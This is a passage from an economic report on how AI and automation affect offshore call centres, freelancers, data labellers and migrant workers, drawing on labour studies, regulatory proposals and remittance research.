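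The Senate bill went to the commerce committee the day it was introduced and was still there in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. A union official was still campaigning for it in October, in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if neither chamber acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Texas, Louisiana and New York have already passed similar laws, the podcast reports, and Michigan is considering two bills.

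The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadband companies, thinks it may have the legal authority to restrict offshore customer service without a new law. It released its plans in March 2026 and published them in April as a proposed rule, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), but had not adopted a final rule by early December. The plans would limit the share of customer service calls that telephone, internet, cable and satellite television providers handle abroad. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Sweeping New Call Center Onshoring Rules* notes that the FCC has not chosen the limit but asks whether it should be 30 per cent. Customers could ask for a transfer to the United States, and staff there would have to handle calls that involve sensitive details such as credit card numbers. Steptoe's *Press 1 for America*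 adds that the FCC is considering extending some rules to companies in other industries.

These proposals could already affect hiring, because a client that expects new restrictions may postpone an expansion in Manila. Punongbayan considers this plausible and wants researchers to study it separately from automation. The proposals can't explain much of the Philippine slowdown in 2025, though, because the Senate bill appeared only in the second half of that year and the FCC acted after the year ended. They could better explain the weaker projections for 2026 and 2027.

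Restrictions on offshoring could also speed up automation. In the earlier example, each query costs a telephone company $3 with offshore staff, $6 with American staff, and $2.50 with AI and American backup. If the company were barred from using offshore staff, it would have a stronger reason to install AI and would be unlikely to pay $6 for American staff. The United States would then gain far fewer jobs than the Philippines lost.

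A percentage cap might not restrict offshoring if the FCC counts calls resolved by AI as domestic. Suppose the limit is 30 per cent of all calls and AI resolves 76 per cent. The company could then send the remaining 24 per cent to Manila and still comply. If the FCC counts only calls that people answer, Manila could keep no more than 30 per cent of the remainder, or about 7 calls in every 100. The 76 per cent is Fin's average for its own service, and phone calls may be harder to resolve than chats.

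India's software firms have less to fear from rules about call centres. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes their weak demand to economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension as well as to AI's effect on prices. Clients worried about a recession also delay projects and bargain harder, so slow growth alone is weak evidence of AI's effect. Clients' requests to share productivity gains are more closely tied to AI, because they depend on the client believing that AI has cut the hours needed. In both countries, these requests are the clearest sign so far that AI is reducing what foreign clients pay for a given amount of work.

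### Retraining

Both countries' industries hope workers will move into jobs that are harder to automate. In the Philippines, these include health-care administration, financial analysis and the supervision of automated systems. IBPAP has worked with the education department to set up work placements for senior high school students. It is also developing courses with the higher education commission and starting in-company training with two other government agencies, SunStar reports. TCS says its employees spent 17.1 million hours on learning in the latest quarter, which comes to about 29 hours each.

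These are measures of effort. Neither IBPAP's description of its programmes nor TCS's figures include how many trainees moved into a new kind of job, how long they stayed or what they earned. Madrid's statement about redeployed workers comes closest to reporting a result, but it has no numbers and does not mention pay. A call-centre worker who moves to another client account after theirs is automated keeps a job but may not have learned a safer occupation.

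Punongbayan asks what workers should retrain for, and proposes tying public money to jobs that employers are trying to fill. He would judge programmes by placement, retention and earnings. Those results would also need to be compared with those of similar people who didn't take the course. If 70 of 100 trainees found work, but 65 of 100 similar people found it without the course, the programme helped about five of the trainees find work. The Philippines would need to measure this difference before relying on retraining to replace the jobs of its 1.68 million contact-centre workers.

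## Freelancing, data labelling and other intermediary services

When outsourcing firms in Manila and Bengaluru lose business, the loss eventually shows up in statistics because the firms have offices and payrolls. Lost work is much less likely to show up when it affects a designer in Dhaka who sells logos online, or a Venezuelan who labels images at home for an AI company. Both provide intermediary services, which process or pass on information between foreign buyers and sellers. Other examples are translation, transcription and the administration of companies in small financial centres.

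### What each service sells

Freelancers in Pakistan and Bangladesh find clients through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where they bid for jobs that clients post. Many jobs are small, such as a logo or a product description, and AI can do all of the work, so the client never posts the job. The cost condition for call centres applies here too, but AI also saves the client the time spent reading dozens of bids, which may be worth more than the fee for a $20 job.

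Translators usually charge by the word. Suppose a translator working at 300 words an hour and 8 cents a word earns $24 an hour. If software writes a first draft, the translator might correct 900 words an hour at 3 cents a word and earn $27. But a client with a 9,000-word manual now pays $270 instead of $720 and buys 10 hours of work instead of 30, so the translator needs three times as many words to stay busy. Transcription has changed in much the same way. Speech recognition software produces the text, and a person corrects names and mumbled passages.

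Companies that build AI pay data labellers to make judgments, such as which part of a photo shows a pedestrian or which of two chatbot answers is better. Content moderators make similar judgments about social media posts. AI can make the easy judgments, leaving the doubtful ones to people.

A foreign investor who wants to put money into India or Africa may set up a company in Mauritius because of its tax treaties and courts. For an annual fee, a local company administrator supplies directors, keeps the accounts, files tax returns and checks where the money came from. AI can do much of the bookkeeping and document checking, but it cannot serve as a resident director.

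### Which freelance work has lost orders

The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork. It reports how each kind of work's share of Upwork job posts changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The table shows some of the larger changes and some that matter for poorer countries.

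| Kind of work | Share of posts, early 2025 | Share of posts, early 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 5.5% | 7.8% | +41% |
| Video and animation | 8.6% | 10.0% | +16% |
| Customer service and technical support | 1.1% | 1.2% | +10% |
| Software testing | 8.1% | 8.7% | +7% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.4% | 3.2% | −6% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.8% | 5.2% | −12% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.4% | 1.1% | −22% |
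| Content writing | 1.8% | 1.3% | −31% |

Web development fell the most of any category in absolute terms, by about 2 percentage points. Contract law and immigration law gained, but those gains are of little use to most freelancers in Lahore or Dhaka.

A category can gain a larger share of job posts without gaining jobs if the total is falling. Upwork posts fell overall between early 2023 and early 2025, and posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast. If the total fell by a fifth, a category whose share grew by a third would have only about 7 per cent more posts.

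Chin and colleagues also compared demand for freelancers on Upwork with what people use ChatGPT for. In 43 of 63 categories, the pattern was what one would expect if AI were replacing freelancers, with categories prominent in ChatGPT use losing share on Upwork and the others gaining it. The comparison is descriptive, and both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers. The researchers also report that posts involving AI offer fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts in the same category and month, but those projects tend to require slightly more of the freelancer.

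To separate AI's effect from a general slump, economists compare changes in exposed and unexposed fields. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had all won work in 2022. They scored each freelancer's field by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. The estimate is then

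effect of AI = change in contracts in exposed fields − change in contracts in unexposed fields

where each change runs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to after it. Contracts in the most exposed field, translation, fell by about 7.0 per cent relative to a field with no exposure. Over the last four quarters, to March 2026, the gap was 9.6 per cent. The median freelancer has a score of 0.22, for which the 7.0 per cent estimate implies a fall of only about 2 per cent.

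Actual losses are probably larger. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up and closed their account before March 2026, and it counts contracts rather than pay. The economists also add one to each freelancer's quarterly count to include quarters with no work, which shrinks the percentages. For someone who used to win two contracts a quarter, a 7 per cent drop is therefore 7 per cent of three, or 0.21 of a contract, which is more than 10 per cent of the original two.

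Clients in exposed fields also gave less weight to freelancers' experience, education and ratings, and slightly more to price. A Pakistani translator who spent ten years building a reputation therefore benefits less from it. In the last four quarters, orders shifted from more expensive to cheaper freelancers by about 8 per cent more in the most exposed field than in unexposed ones. This could help countries whose freelancers compete on price, though some of the orders may have moved to cheaper freelancers in the same country.

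The early evidence covers the first months after ChatGPT's release, when AI tools were far weaker than they are now. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that relies on manual skills. Hui and colleagues, summarising their study for Brookings, reported that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had only 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that established freelancers kept most of their clients while newcomers found fewer openings.

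The studies differ on whether beginners or experts lose more, but their results are compatible. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release about the same research by Hui and colleagues, says the top performers suffered most. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In fields where AI complements people, such as machine learning, skilled freelancers gained work and novices lost it. A good writer's advantage shrinks when AI can write the text, but when AI can only help, clients want someone who knows how to use it.

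### Lower prices in Bangladesh and Kenya

Contract counts don't show whether freelancers who keep their clients earn less per job. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. One said his fellow designers had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charge one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then design templates and AI. AI makes logos easier to draw but doesn't make buyers easier to find, and a designer who charges two dollars instead of five has to sell two and a half times as many logos to earn the same money.

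Another freelancer said that clients offer less because "I can do this with AI, too", which they can say without having tried it. Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each worker takes up AI to keep ahead, but rivals and clients have the same tools, so the price falls for everyone. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how prices can fall but can't establish how often this happens. Participants mostly expected beginners and people with basic skills to lose out, which would close the usual way into the trade.

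Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, is somewhat more hopeful about Kenya. His model estimates that AI will greatly change writing, virtual assistance, transcription and web development but pose a smaller threat to livelihoods, partly because it also saves time on unpaid tasks. This seems too optimistic, because if every freelancer can write a bid in one minute instead of twenty, each job attracts more bids and nobody's chance of winning improves. The 52 freelancers Latif surveyed in Nairobi did report stiffer competition, though workers who had adapted their skills saw a different risk of losing work from the one the model estimated.

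### Labelling data for systems that learn to label

A client can reuse a labeller's work, whereas a call-centre worker has to answer each new customer. A company that has bought 100,000 labelled street scenes can train a model on them and have the model label the next million. People check only the scenes on which the model's confidence is low, and their corrections improve the next version. If they check one scene in five, the million scenes require 200,000 human labels, and if the next version reduces that to one in twenty, they require 50,000. Content moderators are in the same position, since their decisions become training data for automatic filters.

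Demand for labels lasts only as long as AI companies want to teach their systems something new. So far they have, and The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) still described the workforce as expanding in August. But *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that language models now handle much of the simple labelling that once took large crowds. Its researchers used disagreements between models to find the hard cases and had experts work on those. With a small amount of this help, the models revised the labelling rules and outperformed rules that experts had written by hand.

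Venezuelans have already been through much of this cycle. When their currency became nearly worthless around 2018, educated people signed up for labelling work to earn dollars. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reports that they made up as much as 75 per cent of the workforce at companies such as Mighty AI and Scale AI that year. Workers and researchers told Rest of World that such jobs have become scarce and badly paid since generative AI arrived. Those who remain have no formal contracts and compete for tasks worth a few cents each.

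In Kenya the cause of the losses is less clear. Sama, a San Francisco labelling firm with a large office in Nairobi, announced 1,108 job cuts there in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November the firm told its creditors it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits, Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. HapaKenya (2026) reports speculation that Meta left because of a scandal over private footage from its smart glasses, which workers in Nairobi had to review. None of this points to automation, but it does show how far Kenyan outsourcing depends on a few foreign technology companies, as allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* notes.

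### A map of African data work

For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with a union of content moderators to find out which companies do this work and where. They identified 17 firms that together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Six are headquartered in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. The firms' clients are mainly North American and European.

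The map shows how widely the industry has spread but not how many people it employs. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on Africa's data workers. Counting them would be hard because some companies describe themselves only as call centres, and some workers label data, moderate posts and answer customers in the same job. Other firms have no African office and hire people who work from home.

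The researchers also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Nearly a quarter of those who described their contracts had one shorter than three months, which a firm can let expire if it needs fewer people. The union distributed the questionnaire, and 83 per cent of respondents were out of work when they answered it, so the results may overstate how bad conditions are. Still, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) also describes labellers in Nairobi who often earn just a few dollars a day.

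### Who gets the expert work

AI companies now spend heavily on feedback from people with professional knowledge. *Mercor*, Kim's profile of a company that recruits such people, describes how they judge a model's answers, write examples of better and worse ones, try to make the model misbehave, and build practice environments in which it can learn a job. A lawyer might write a contract dispute and a marking scheme, and the model then attempts the case thousands of times, so one good problem replaces many simple labels.

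Much of this money goes to rich countries. Gad Allon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* says that Mercor was among the first to recruit highly skilled Americans for such work, whereas earlier firms paid crowds in developing countries pennies. Allon writes that Mercor pays contractors $1.5 million a day. That would pay more than 110,000 Kenyan labellers at $400 a month.

Education only partly explains who gets expert feedback work. The moderators who helped to write the African study all have university degrees, in subjects such as psychology and management. But an AI company that sells to American hospitals and law firms wants people who know American medicine and law, and it may trust an American credential more than a Kenyan one. Kenyan doctors and Pakistani engineers could do a good part of the work, probably for less, and some surely do already. This work would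 replace only a small part of what labellers lose, because it needs fewer people and mostly different ones.

### Where a country would notice the loss

In Pakistan, Bangladesh and Kenya, a collapse in this work would hurt the workers far more than the national economy. If Sama's 1,108 workers each earned $500 a month, they brought Kenya about $6.6 million a year, just over 0.1 per cent of what Kenyan migrants send home. Even if 100,000 Kenyans did such work for $400 a month, their pay would come to $480 million a year, less than 0.5 per cent of GDP.

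Pakistan and Bangladesh lack a complete count of freelance income. Some of it stays in online accounts abroad, and banks may record the rest as family remittances. If Pakistani freelancers brought in $1 billion a year, losing half of it would cost the country about as much foreign currency as a 1.5 per cent fall in remittances. The loss would be much worse for the freelancers' households. Eighteen of the 30 freelancers in Hasan's study supported their families fully or in part.

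Venezuela has no trustworthy figure either, and its foreign income depends far more on oil than on labelling. The effect on Madagascar is harder to judge because there is no count of its outsourced office jobs. It does this work for French companies, partly because of colonial ties, and its economy is so small that losing several thousand of these jobs would hurt it more than the same loss would hurt Kenya.

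Mauritius has the most to lose as a country, because it has only about 1.3 million people and finance produces more than a tenth of its GDP. That share includes banks and insurers that serve local customers, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how much of the rest AI could affect. An investor who automates a company's bookkeeping still needs the company to be in Mauritius, whereas a retailer that automates its customer service no longer needs call-centre workers in Manila. But if one accountant can look after 60 companies instead of 20, the island needs a third as many accountants for the same number of companies. The government would keep its licence fees and company taxes, at least until competition pushed these charges down, but local graduates would lose one of their main routes into well-paid work.

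## Whether machines replace migrant workers

A data labeller in Nairobi and the company in California that buys the labels only exchange files, so software can replace the labeller as soon as it is good enough. Most migrants went abroad because their work has to be done in person, such as driving children to school in Riyadh or nailing down shingles in Texas. Replacing them takes machines that can move around and handle objects, which have improved more slowly than AI agents. Indian programmers in the United States are the large exception, because their work can be delivered as files.

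### Which jobs migrants do

The table covers Saudi Arabia, which hosts more foreign workers than any other Gulf state, along with Russia and the United States. The last column is a rough judgement about late 2026. "Neither yet" means that neither language models nor mobile machines can do most of the job at a price employers would pay.

| Host | Work | Migrants doing it | Exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|
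| Saudi Arabia | Construction | 2.99 million (2025) | neither yet |
| Saudi Arabia | Household servants and cleaners | 1.80 million (2023) | neither yet |
| Saudi Arabia | Household drivers | 1.79 million (2023) | driverless vehicles |
| Russia | Construction | 43% of Tajik returnees | neither yet |
| Russia | Community, social and personal services | 18% of Tajik returnees | neither yet |
| Russia | Transport, storage and communication | 11% of Tajik returnees | driverless vehicles |
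| United States | Driving and moving goods | 2.9 million (2025) | driverless vehicles, mobile robots |
| United States | Construction | 2.9 million (2025) | neither yet |
| United States | Cleaning and groundskeeping | 2.2 million (2025) | mostly neither yet |
| United States | Computing and mathematics | 1.9 million (2025) | language models |
| United States | Preparing and serving food | 1.9 million (2025) | neither yet |
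| United States | Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.4 million (2025) | mobile robots, for some tasks |

Language models threaten little of the income that migrants earn in Saudi Arabia. Domestic work now employs more foreigners there than construction does, and CEIC's *Saudi Arabia Employment* puts the number of foreign domestic workers at 4.14 million in September 2025. GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration that republishes official statistics, counts 10.2 million foreigners who worked outside private homes in late 2025. Only 56,000 of them were clerks, while 5.5 million were in elementary occupations, which are simple and mostly manual. The number of clerks fell in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and has since recovered. The construction figure comes from GLMM's *Saudi Arabia*, and the household figures come from its *Non-Saudi domestic workers by sex and main group of household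 occupations*.

The shares for Russia come from the *Return Migrant Worker Survey* (2024), for which IOM, the UN's migration agency, interviewed 978 people who had returned to Tajikistan, nearly all from Russia. The shares are approximate because interviewers found respondents through other respondents and the survey misses Tajiks who have settled in Russia. They still support the view that Tajik migrants are less exposed to generative AI than the average Russian worker, whatever the remittance-adjusted index implies.

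The American numbers come from applying the percentages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026) to the 31.3 million foreign-born people with jobs, who include citizens and migrants from rich countries. Foreign-born people hold 19 per cent of all American jobs, but about a third of those in construction, 38 per cent of those in cleaning and groundskeeping, and 29 per cent of those in computing. Many of the foreign-born computing workers came from India on an H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates. Indians made up 71 per cent of H-1B recipients in the 2026 fiscal year, New India Abroad reports, and 64 per cent of H-1B jobs are in computing.

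### What factory robots did to migration

Migrants have already lived through one wave of automation. The World Bank study *The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States* (Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz, 2025) used censuses and large household surveys to follow migrants from Central America and the Dominican Republic between 1970 and 2021, mainly those who had arrived in the previous three years. Nearly half of these migrants had production jobs in 1970, but only 8 per cent did in 2021. Construction is now their largest field, and more of them work as cooks, servers, cleaners and drivers.

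Other migrants and US-born workers also left production, but they moved towards management, computing and other work that needs a degree. About half of recent migrants from other regions have finished university, but most from Central America and the Dominican Republic have not finished secondary school. The region's migrants seem to have taken the low-paid jobs that grew alongside the new technology. Their real hourly pay rose by only 0.2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2021, so families at home gained much more from the number of migrants than from increases in their pay.

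The economists then checked whether areas whose industries installed more robots drew fewer migrants from the region. They compared 741 local labour markets over two periods, 2000 to 2010 and 2010 to 2019, and found no effect on total numbers in either. But in the second period, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with about 60 fewer migrants with at least some higher education in each area. Their employment rate also fell by about 0.4 percentage points.

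Nearly half of the educated migrants were in jobs that need little education, such as cleaning and food preparation, and the industries that employed them were not the ones buying robots. This is therefore weak evidence that machines had begun to take skilled work. Viollaz and colleagues suspect an indirect cause. In the 2000s automation made the economy more productive, and people spent some of the gains on services that migrants provide. That extra demand seems to have weakened after 2010.

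"No effect" here means the economists could not detect one. Their estimate for 2010 to 2019 is consistent with anything from a loss of about 290 migrants per area to a gain of about 100. The average area had roughly 1,750 migrants from the region who had come in the past ten years. Because the method compares areas with one another, it would miss a fall in demand that hit the whole country equally. Viollaz and colleagues do not claim that robots caused any of these changes.

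A second American study has a stronger design and reaches a different conclusion about where migrants live. In *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, Chopra and Mukherji (2024) compared 722 areas between 1990 and 2015. A local boom or slump could affect both robot use and migration, so they predicted each area's robot use from its industries in 1970 and the spread of robots in five European countries. *How Immigrant Mobility Helps Local Labour Markets Adjust to Automation*, Mukherji's summary of the published version, reports that one more robot per thousand workers cut the growth of the low-skilled immigrant population by about 5.5 percentage points and that of the low-skilled native population by about 1 point.

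Immigrants avoided or left areas with more robots, but the robots had no significant effect on arrivals from abroad. A family in Honduras may hardly notice if the person who supports it moves from a car plant in Detroit to a building site in Houston, but it will notice a pay cut. Chopra and Mukherji found that low-skilled immigrants in the affected areas lost more work and pay than natives did.

*Technological Change and Immigration* (Giesing and Rude, 2022) found a similar pattern in Germany. Across 403 counties, robots left total immigration unchanged but lowered migrants' share of manufacturing jobs. Migrants' wages fell while natives' wages rose. Counties where employers wanted AI skills attracted more immigrants, but this result is weak evidence about the effects of today's AI agents because the measure comes from job adverts between 2014 and 2020, so it mostly captures companies hiring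 people to build AI systems.

All three studies concern industrial robots, most of which stand in one place in a factory. Migrants who lost factory work could move to building sites and kitchens because robots were rare there. In the American data, construction and services had the slowest growth in robot use. Migrants would have fewer of these jobs to move to if mobile robots learned to do building and kitchen work. Viollaz and colleagues put the average probability of automation for the region's migrants at about 70 per cent, higher than for any other group of migrants. They used a 2017 measure that includes mobile robots but does not estimate when automation would happen. Language models are a smaller worry for these migrants because the median migrant from the region has 16 per cent of tasks exposed, compared with 44 per cent for US workers.

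### How a shortage of migrants leads to automation

An area may have many robots and few migrants because the robots drove migrants away, or because employers bought robots when they couldn't find migrants. Denmark offers a way to separate the two explanations, because between 1986 and 1998 its government spread refugees across the country without regard to their skills or local economic conditions. Later arrivals often settled near people from the same country.

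In *Automation and Low-Skill Labor*, Mann and Pozzoli (2022) studied about 3,000 firms with more than 50 employees from 1995 to 2019. They predicted each municipality's migrant share from where different nationalities lived in 1993, before robots were common. A rise of one percentage point in the share of non-Western migrants among workers lowered the probability that a firm adopted robots by 7 per cent. If 20 in every 100 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, between 18 and 19 would do so after such a rise.

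The likely reason is that a larger migrant share went with lower wages for low-skilled work, which leaves a firm less to save by automating. Mann and Pozzoli had to infer robot adoption from customs records. One of the two product codes they used also covers other machinery, but the result held when they used the narrower code. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Robots and Immigration* (2024), reaches the same conclusion and adds that migrants' age and skills make them especially easy to substitute for robots.

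Suppose a harvesting machine costs a farm $150,000 a year, including loan payments, and does the work of four pickers who cost $32,000 each. The pickers are cheaper, at $128,000. If new visa rules make pickers scarce and their cost rises to $40,000 each, the machine becomes $10,000 cheaper.

Reopening the border may not bring the jobs back. Once a farmer owns a machine, resale value aside, only its running costs count against using it. If a machine that replaces four pickers costs $40,000 a year to run, the pickers would have to work for less than $10,000 each before the farmer had a reason to stop using it. A few years of tight migration policy can therefore remove jobs for much longer than the policy lasts.

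In 1964, the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers. Research that Viollaz and colleagues cite found that employment and wages for American farm workers did not rise afterwards, partly because growers changed their methods or produced less. Tomato growers in California switched to a harvester that engineers had already developed. Growers of crops without a suitable machine had fewer choices.

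### Machines in use and machines on trial

Driverless vehicles are the furthest along. Companies carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel in several American and Chinese cities, and a commercial service opened in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. Driverless lorries haul goods commercially, but mostly in mines and ports and on a few motorway routes.

The price of driverless taxi rides matters a great deal for the 1.8 million foreigners who were driving for Saudi households in 2023. Suppose a family pays its driver $500 a month and provides food and a room worth another $200, for a total of $8,400 a year. Three driverless taxi rides a day at $6 each would cost about $6,600 a year, and five would cost about $11,000, so the family would save money by letting the driver go only if it made few trips. The driver also carries shopping, waits outside the clinic and keeps an eye on the children,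 so many families would probably keep one even if taxis were somewhat cheaper. At $3 a ride, taxis would cost much less than a driver for nearly every family.

Commercial construction robots each do a single task. Contractors can buy or hire machines that print a building's layout on the floor, drill holes in ceilings, tie reinforcing steel or drive piles for solar farms. Bricklaying robots have worked on real houses, but few builders use them. If the tasks robots can now do took up 15 per cent of the hours on a site, automating them everywhere would cut the need for labour by 15 per cent. By comparison, the number of foreign construction workers in Saudi Arabia grew by 66 per cent between early 2021 and late 2025, so booms and slumps in building still affect demand for migrant workers there far more than robots do.

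Dairy farmers have bought milking robots for decades, and growers now buy self-steering tractors and camera-guided weeders. Machines for picking soft fruit, work that employs many seasonal migrants, are still largely at the trial stage because they have to find ripe berries behind the leaves and pick them without bruising them.

Nursing homes in Japan and elsewhere use sensors that detect falls and devices that help staff lift people. Robots that wash, dress or feed frail people are mostly demonstrations, as are the humanoid robots that tidy kitchens in promotional videos. In some of these demonstrations, a person was controlling the robot remotely. If remote control became cheap and reliable, a Filipino cleaner might clean a flat in Dubai from Manila. The Philippines would keep some of the income, but employers would probably pay Manila wages.

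### Falls in migration with other causes

Migration to the Gulf fell sharply in 2026 because of the crisis in the Middle East, not because machines replaced workers. Employment in the six Gulf states had grown from 27.7 million in 2021 to 37.1 million in 2025, mostly because of foreign workers, according to People Matters' *GCC workforce surges by 9.4 million as expatriates dominate labour market growth*. Dhakal's *Nepali workers outflow to GCC drops by 47 per cent* (2026) reports that departures for the Gulf in March were 78 per cent lower than a year earlier in the Philippines and 15 per cent lower in Bangladesh. In *Employment and Social Trends* (2026), the ILO expects migrants to bear a disproportionate share of the job losses.

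The causes are harder to separate for Indian programmers. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B petitions. In the next three months, employers filed 23.1 per cent fewer of the applications required before an H-1B or similar visa, according to the US Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program*. The timing suggests that the fee contributed to the drop. Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026) reports that Indian outsourcing firms have cut new registrations and rely more on visa extensions, transfers and local hiring.

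AI may still have contributed. *For Indians, Silicon Valley's lure is fading with AI layoffs* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes engineers who are put off by both AI-linked job cuts and the immigration crackdown, some of whom now plan to return home. AI and immigration restrictions also reinforce each other, much as they do in farming. A company that must pay an extra $100,000 to bring in a junior programmer has more reason to test whether an AI agent can do the work.

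### Ageing and the need for carers

Rich countries are ageing, which leaves them with fewer workers and more people who need care. UN News (2024) reports that the head of the ILO called migrants "indispensable in addressing global labour shortages". In the United States, foreign-born people hold about 1.4 million health-care support jobs, or 24 per cent of the total, in roles such as home aide and nursing assistant. Another 1.7 million work as doctors, nurses and other health professionals. Little of the hands-on work in these jobs looks ready for automation.

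Care jobs may not replace the income that programmers lose. In 2025 the median foreign-born college graduate in full-time work in the United States earned $1,762 a week, while the median foreign-born worker with only a high school diploma earned $851. If AI eliminated half of the computing jobs that foreign-born people hold, and new carers earned what those high school graduates do, it would take about 2 million new carers to replace the lost income. That is more than the number of foreign-born people who now work in health-care support.

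The gains would also go to different countries. The Philippines trains nurses to work abroad and could do well. A Tajik builder or a Honduran roofer is less likely to become a nursing assistant in Germany, where the job requires good German and often a recognised qualification. Much care work depends on public money, so governments may leave posts empty even when the need is obvious.

Mann and Pozzoli cite two studies which found that ageing speeds up the adoption of robots, for the same reason that a lack of migrants does. A country short of workers may therefore buy robots for its factories while recruiting foreigners for its nursing homes.

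### Whether closed borders produce robots

The economist Lant Pritchett, among others, argues that limits on migration push firms to build machines for jobs that people abroad would gladly take. There is little doubt that they would, as nearly two thirds of the Tajik returnees in the IOM survey planned to go back to the country they had returned from, either to settle there or to keep moving between it and Tajikistan.

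The evidence supports the argument best where a machine already exists. Danish firms bought fewer robots when they had more migrants to hire, and California's tomato growers adopted the harvester when the braceros left. It is much less clear that migration policy decides which machines engineers invent. A company developing a driverless car hopes to replace drivers all over the world, most of whom are not migrants. Abu Dhabi has driverless taxis even though it can recruit as many foreign drivers as it likes. The United States was admitting tens of thousands of foreign programmers a year while its AI companies trained models to program.

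A labor shortage does not always lead employers to use machines. Russia lacked about 4.8 million workers in 2024, according to an estimate cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), yet some regions barred migrants from certain jobs, such as driving taxis in Yakutia. Dagestan didn't have enough workers to dispose of its waste. *Central Asian migrants face Russia's cold shoulder* (Jumaeva, 2025) reports that by August 2025 construction and transport, which employ many Central Asians, had begun to exclude foreigners. The main results that the Carnegie Endowment describes are rising wages and undone work, not automation. Tajik families lose income whether machines take migrants' jobs or migrants are barred from them.

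Supporters of tighter limits on migration sometimes welcome automation because they think scarce labour forces firms to become more productive and to pay local people better. American farm workers' pay did not rise after the bracero programme ended, which is evidence against the claim about pay.

The home country usually loses far more in remittances from the visa rule itself than from the robots the rule encourages. In a Danish municipality with 20,000 workers and 30 firms of the size that Mann and Pozzoli studied, a policy that kept the migrant share two percentage points lower would keep out 400 migrants. By their estimate, it would also raise the share of firms using robots by about 14 per cent, from 20 to 23 per cent, which is less than one additional firm. That firm's robots would have to replace about 400 people to reduce remittances as much as the policy did directly.

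## How lost earnings reach families and the national economy

### What a pay cut does to a family

When migrants earn less, they must spend less, save less or send less home. Edwards and Stambolie (2026), in *Negative shocks travel home*, observed this choice among 29 Fijians working in Australia, mostly in abattoirs and aged care. Interviewers recorded payments by the migrants and their relatives in Fiji every week for five months to a year. On average a migrant took home A$1,968 a fortnight, sent A$458 of it to Fiji, spent A$574 and had A$935 left.

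Employers set the migrants' hours, so the migrants' pay rose and fell for reasons unrelated to their families' needs. Edwards and Stambolie used these changes to estimate the income elasticity of remittances, which is the percentage change in money sent home when a migrant's earnings change by 1 per cent. They estimate it at about 0.3, so a migrant who earns 10 per cent less in a fortnight sends about 3 per cent less. The estimate is uncertain because the study covers so few people, and the stricter of their two statistical tests can't quite rule out zero. But earlier studies of migrants in the United Arab Emirates and the United States found similar elasticities.

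Migrants sent about 14 per cent less in fortnights when their pay was below its usual level, but no more than usual when it was above. They sent about 15 cents less for each dollar of pay they lost. A migrant on average pay who lost a tenth of it, or A$197, would therefore send about A$29 less, a drop of 6 per cent. This makes the elasticity for pay cuts alone closer to 0.6 than to the average of 0.3.

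The relatives relied on remittances for about 90 per cent of their income and spent about 70 per cent of what they received. When remittances fell by 10 per cent, their spending fell by about 7 per cent in the same fortnight.

A lasting pay cut probably costs the family more than these figures suggest. When migrants earn less in a fortnight, they absorb most of the loss by saving less, but much of what they save goes to Fiji later, as a lump sum or as cash carried in luggage. The study counted only money transfers. If low pay continued for a year, the family's regular payments might change little, but there might be no money for a large expense such as a new roof.

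### Why losing a job is different

The elasticity applies to migrants who still have work. A migrant who loses their job may keep sending money for a while and then stop. The average Fijian in the study needed A$1,032 a fortnight to cover living costs and remittances, so six months of saving at the average rate would cover both for more than five months. One migrant sent A$300 to his mother and children when he was unable to work. Few migrants in Russia or the Gulf earn enough to save that much. Many migrants there also have visas tied to their jobs, so they may have to leave before their savings run out.

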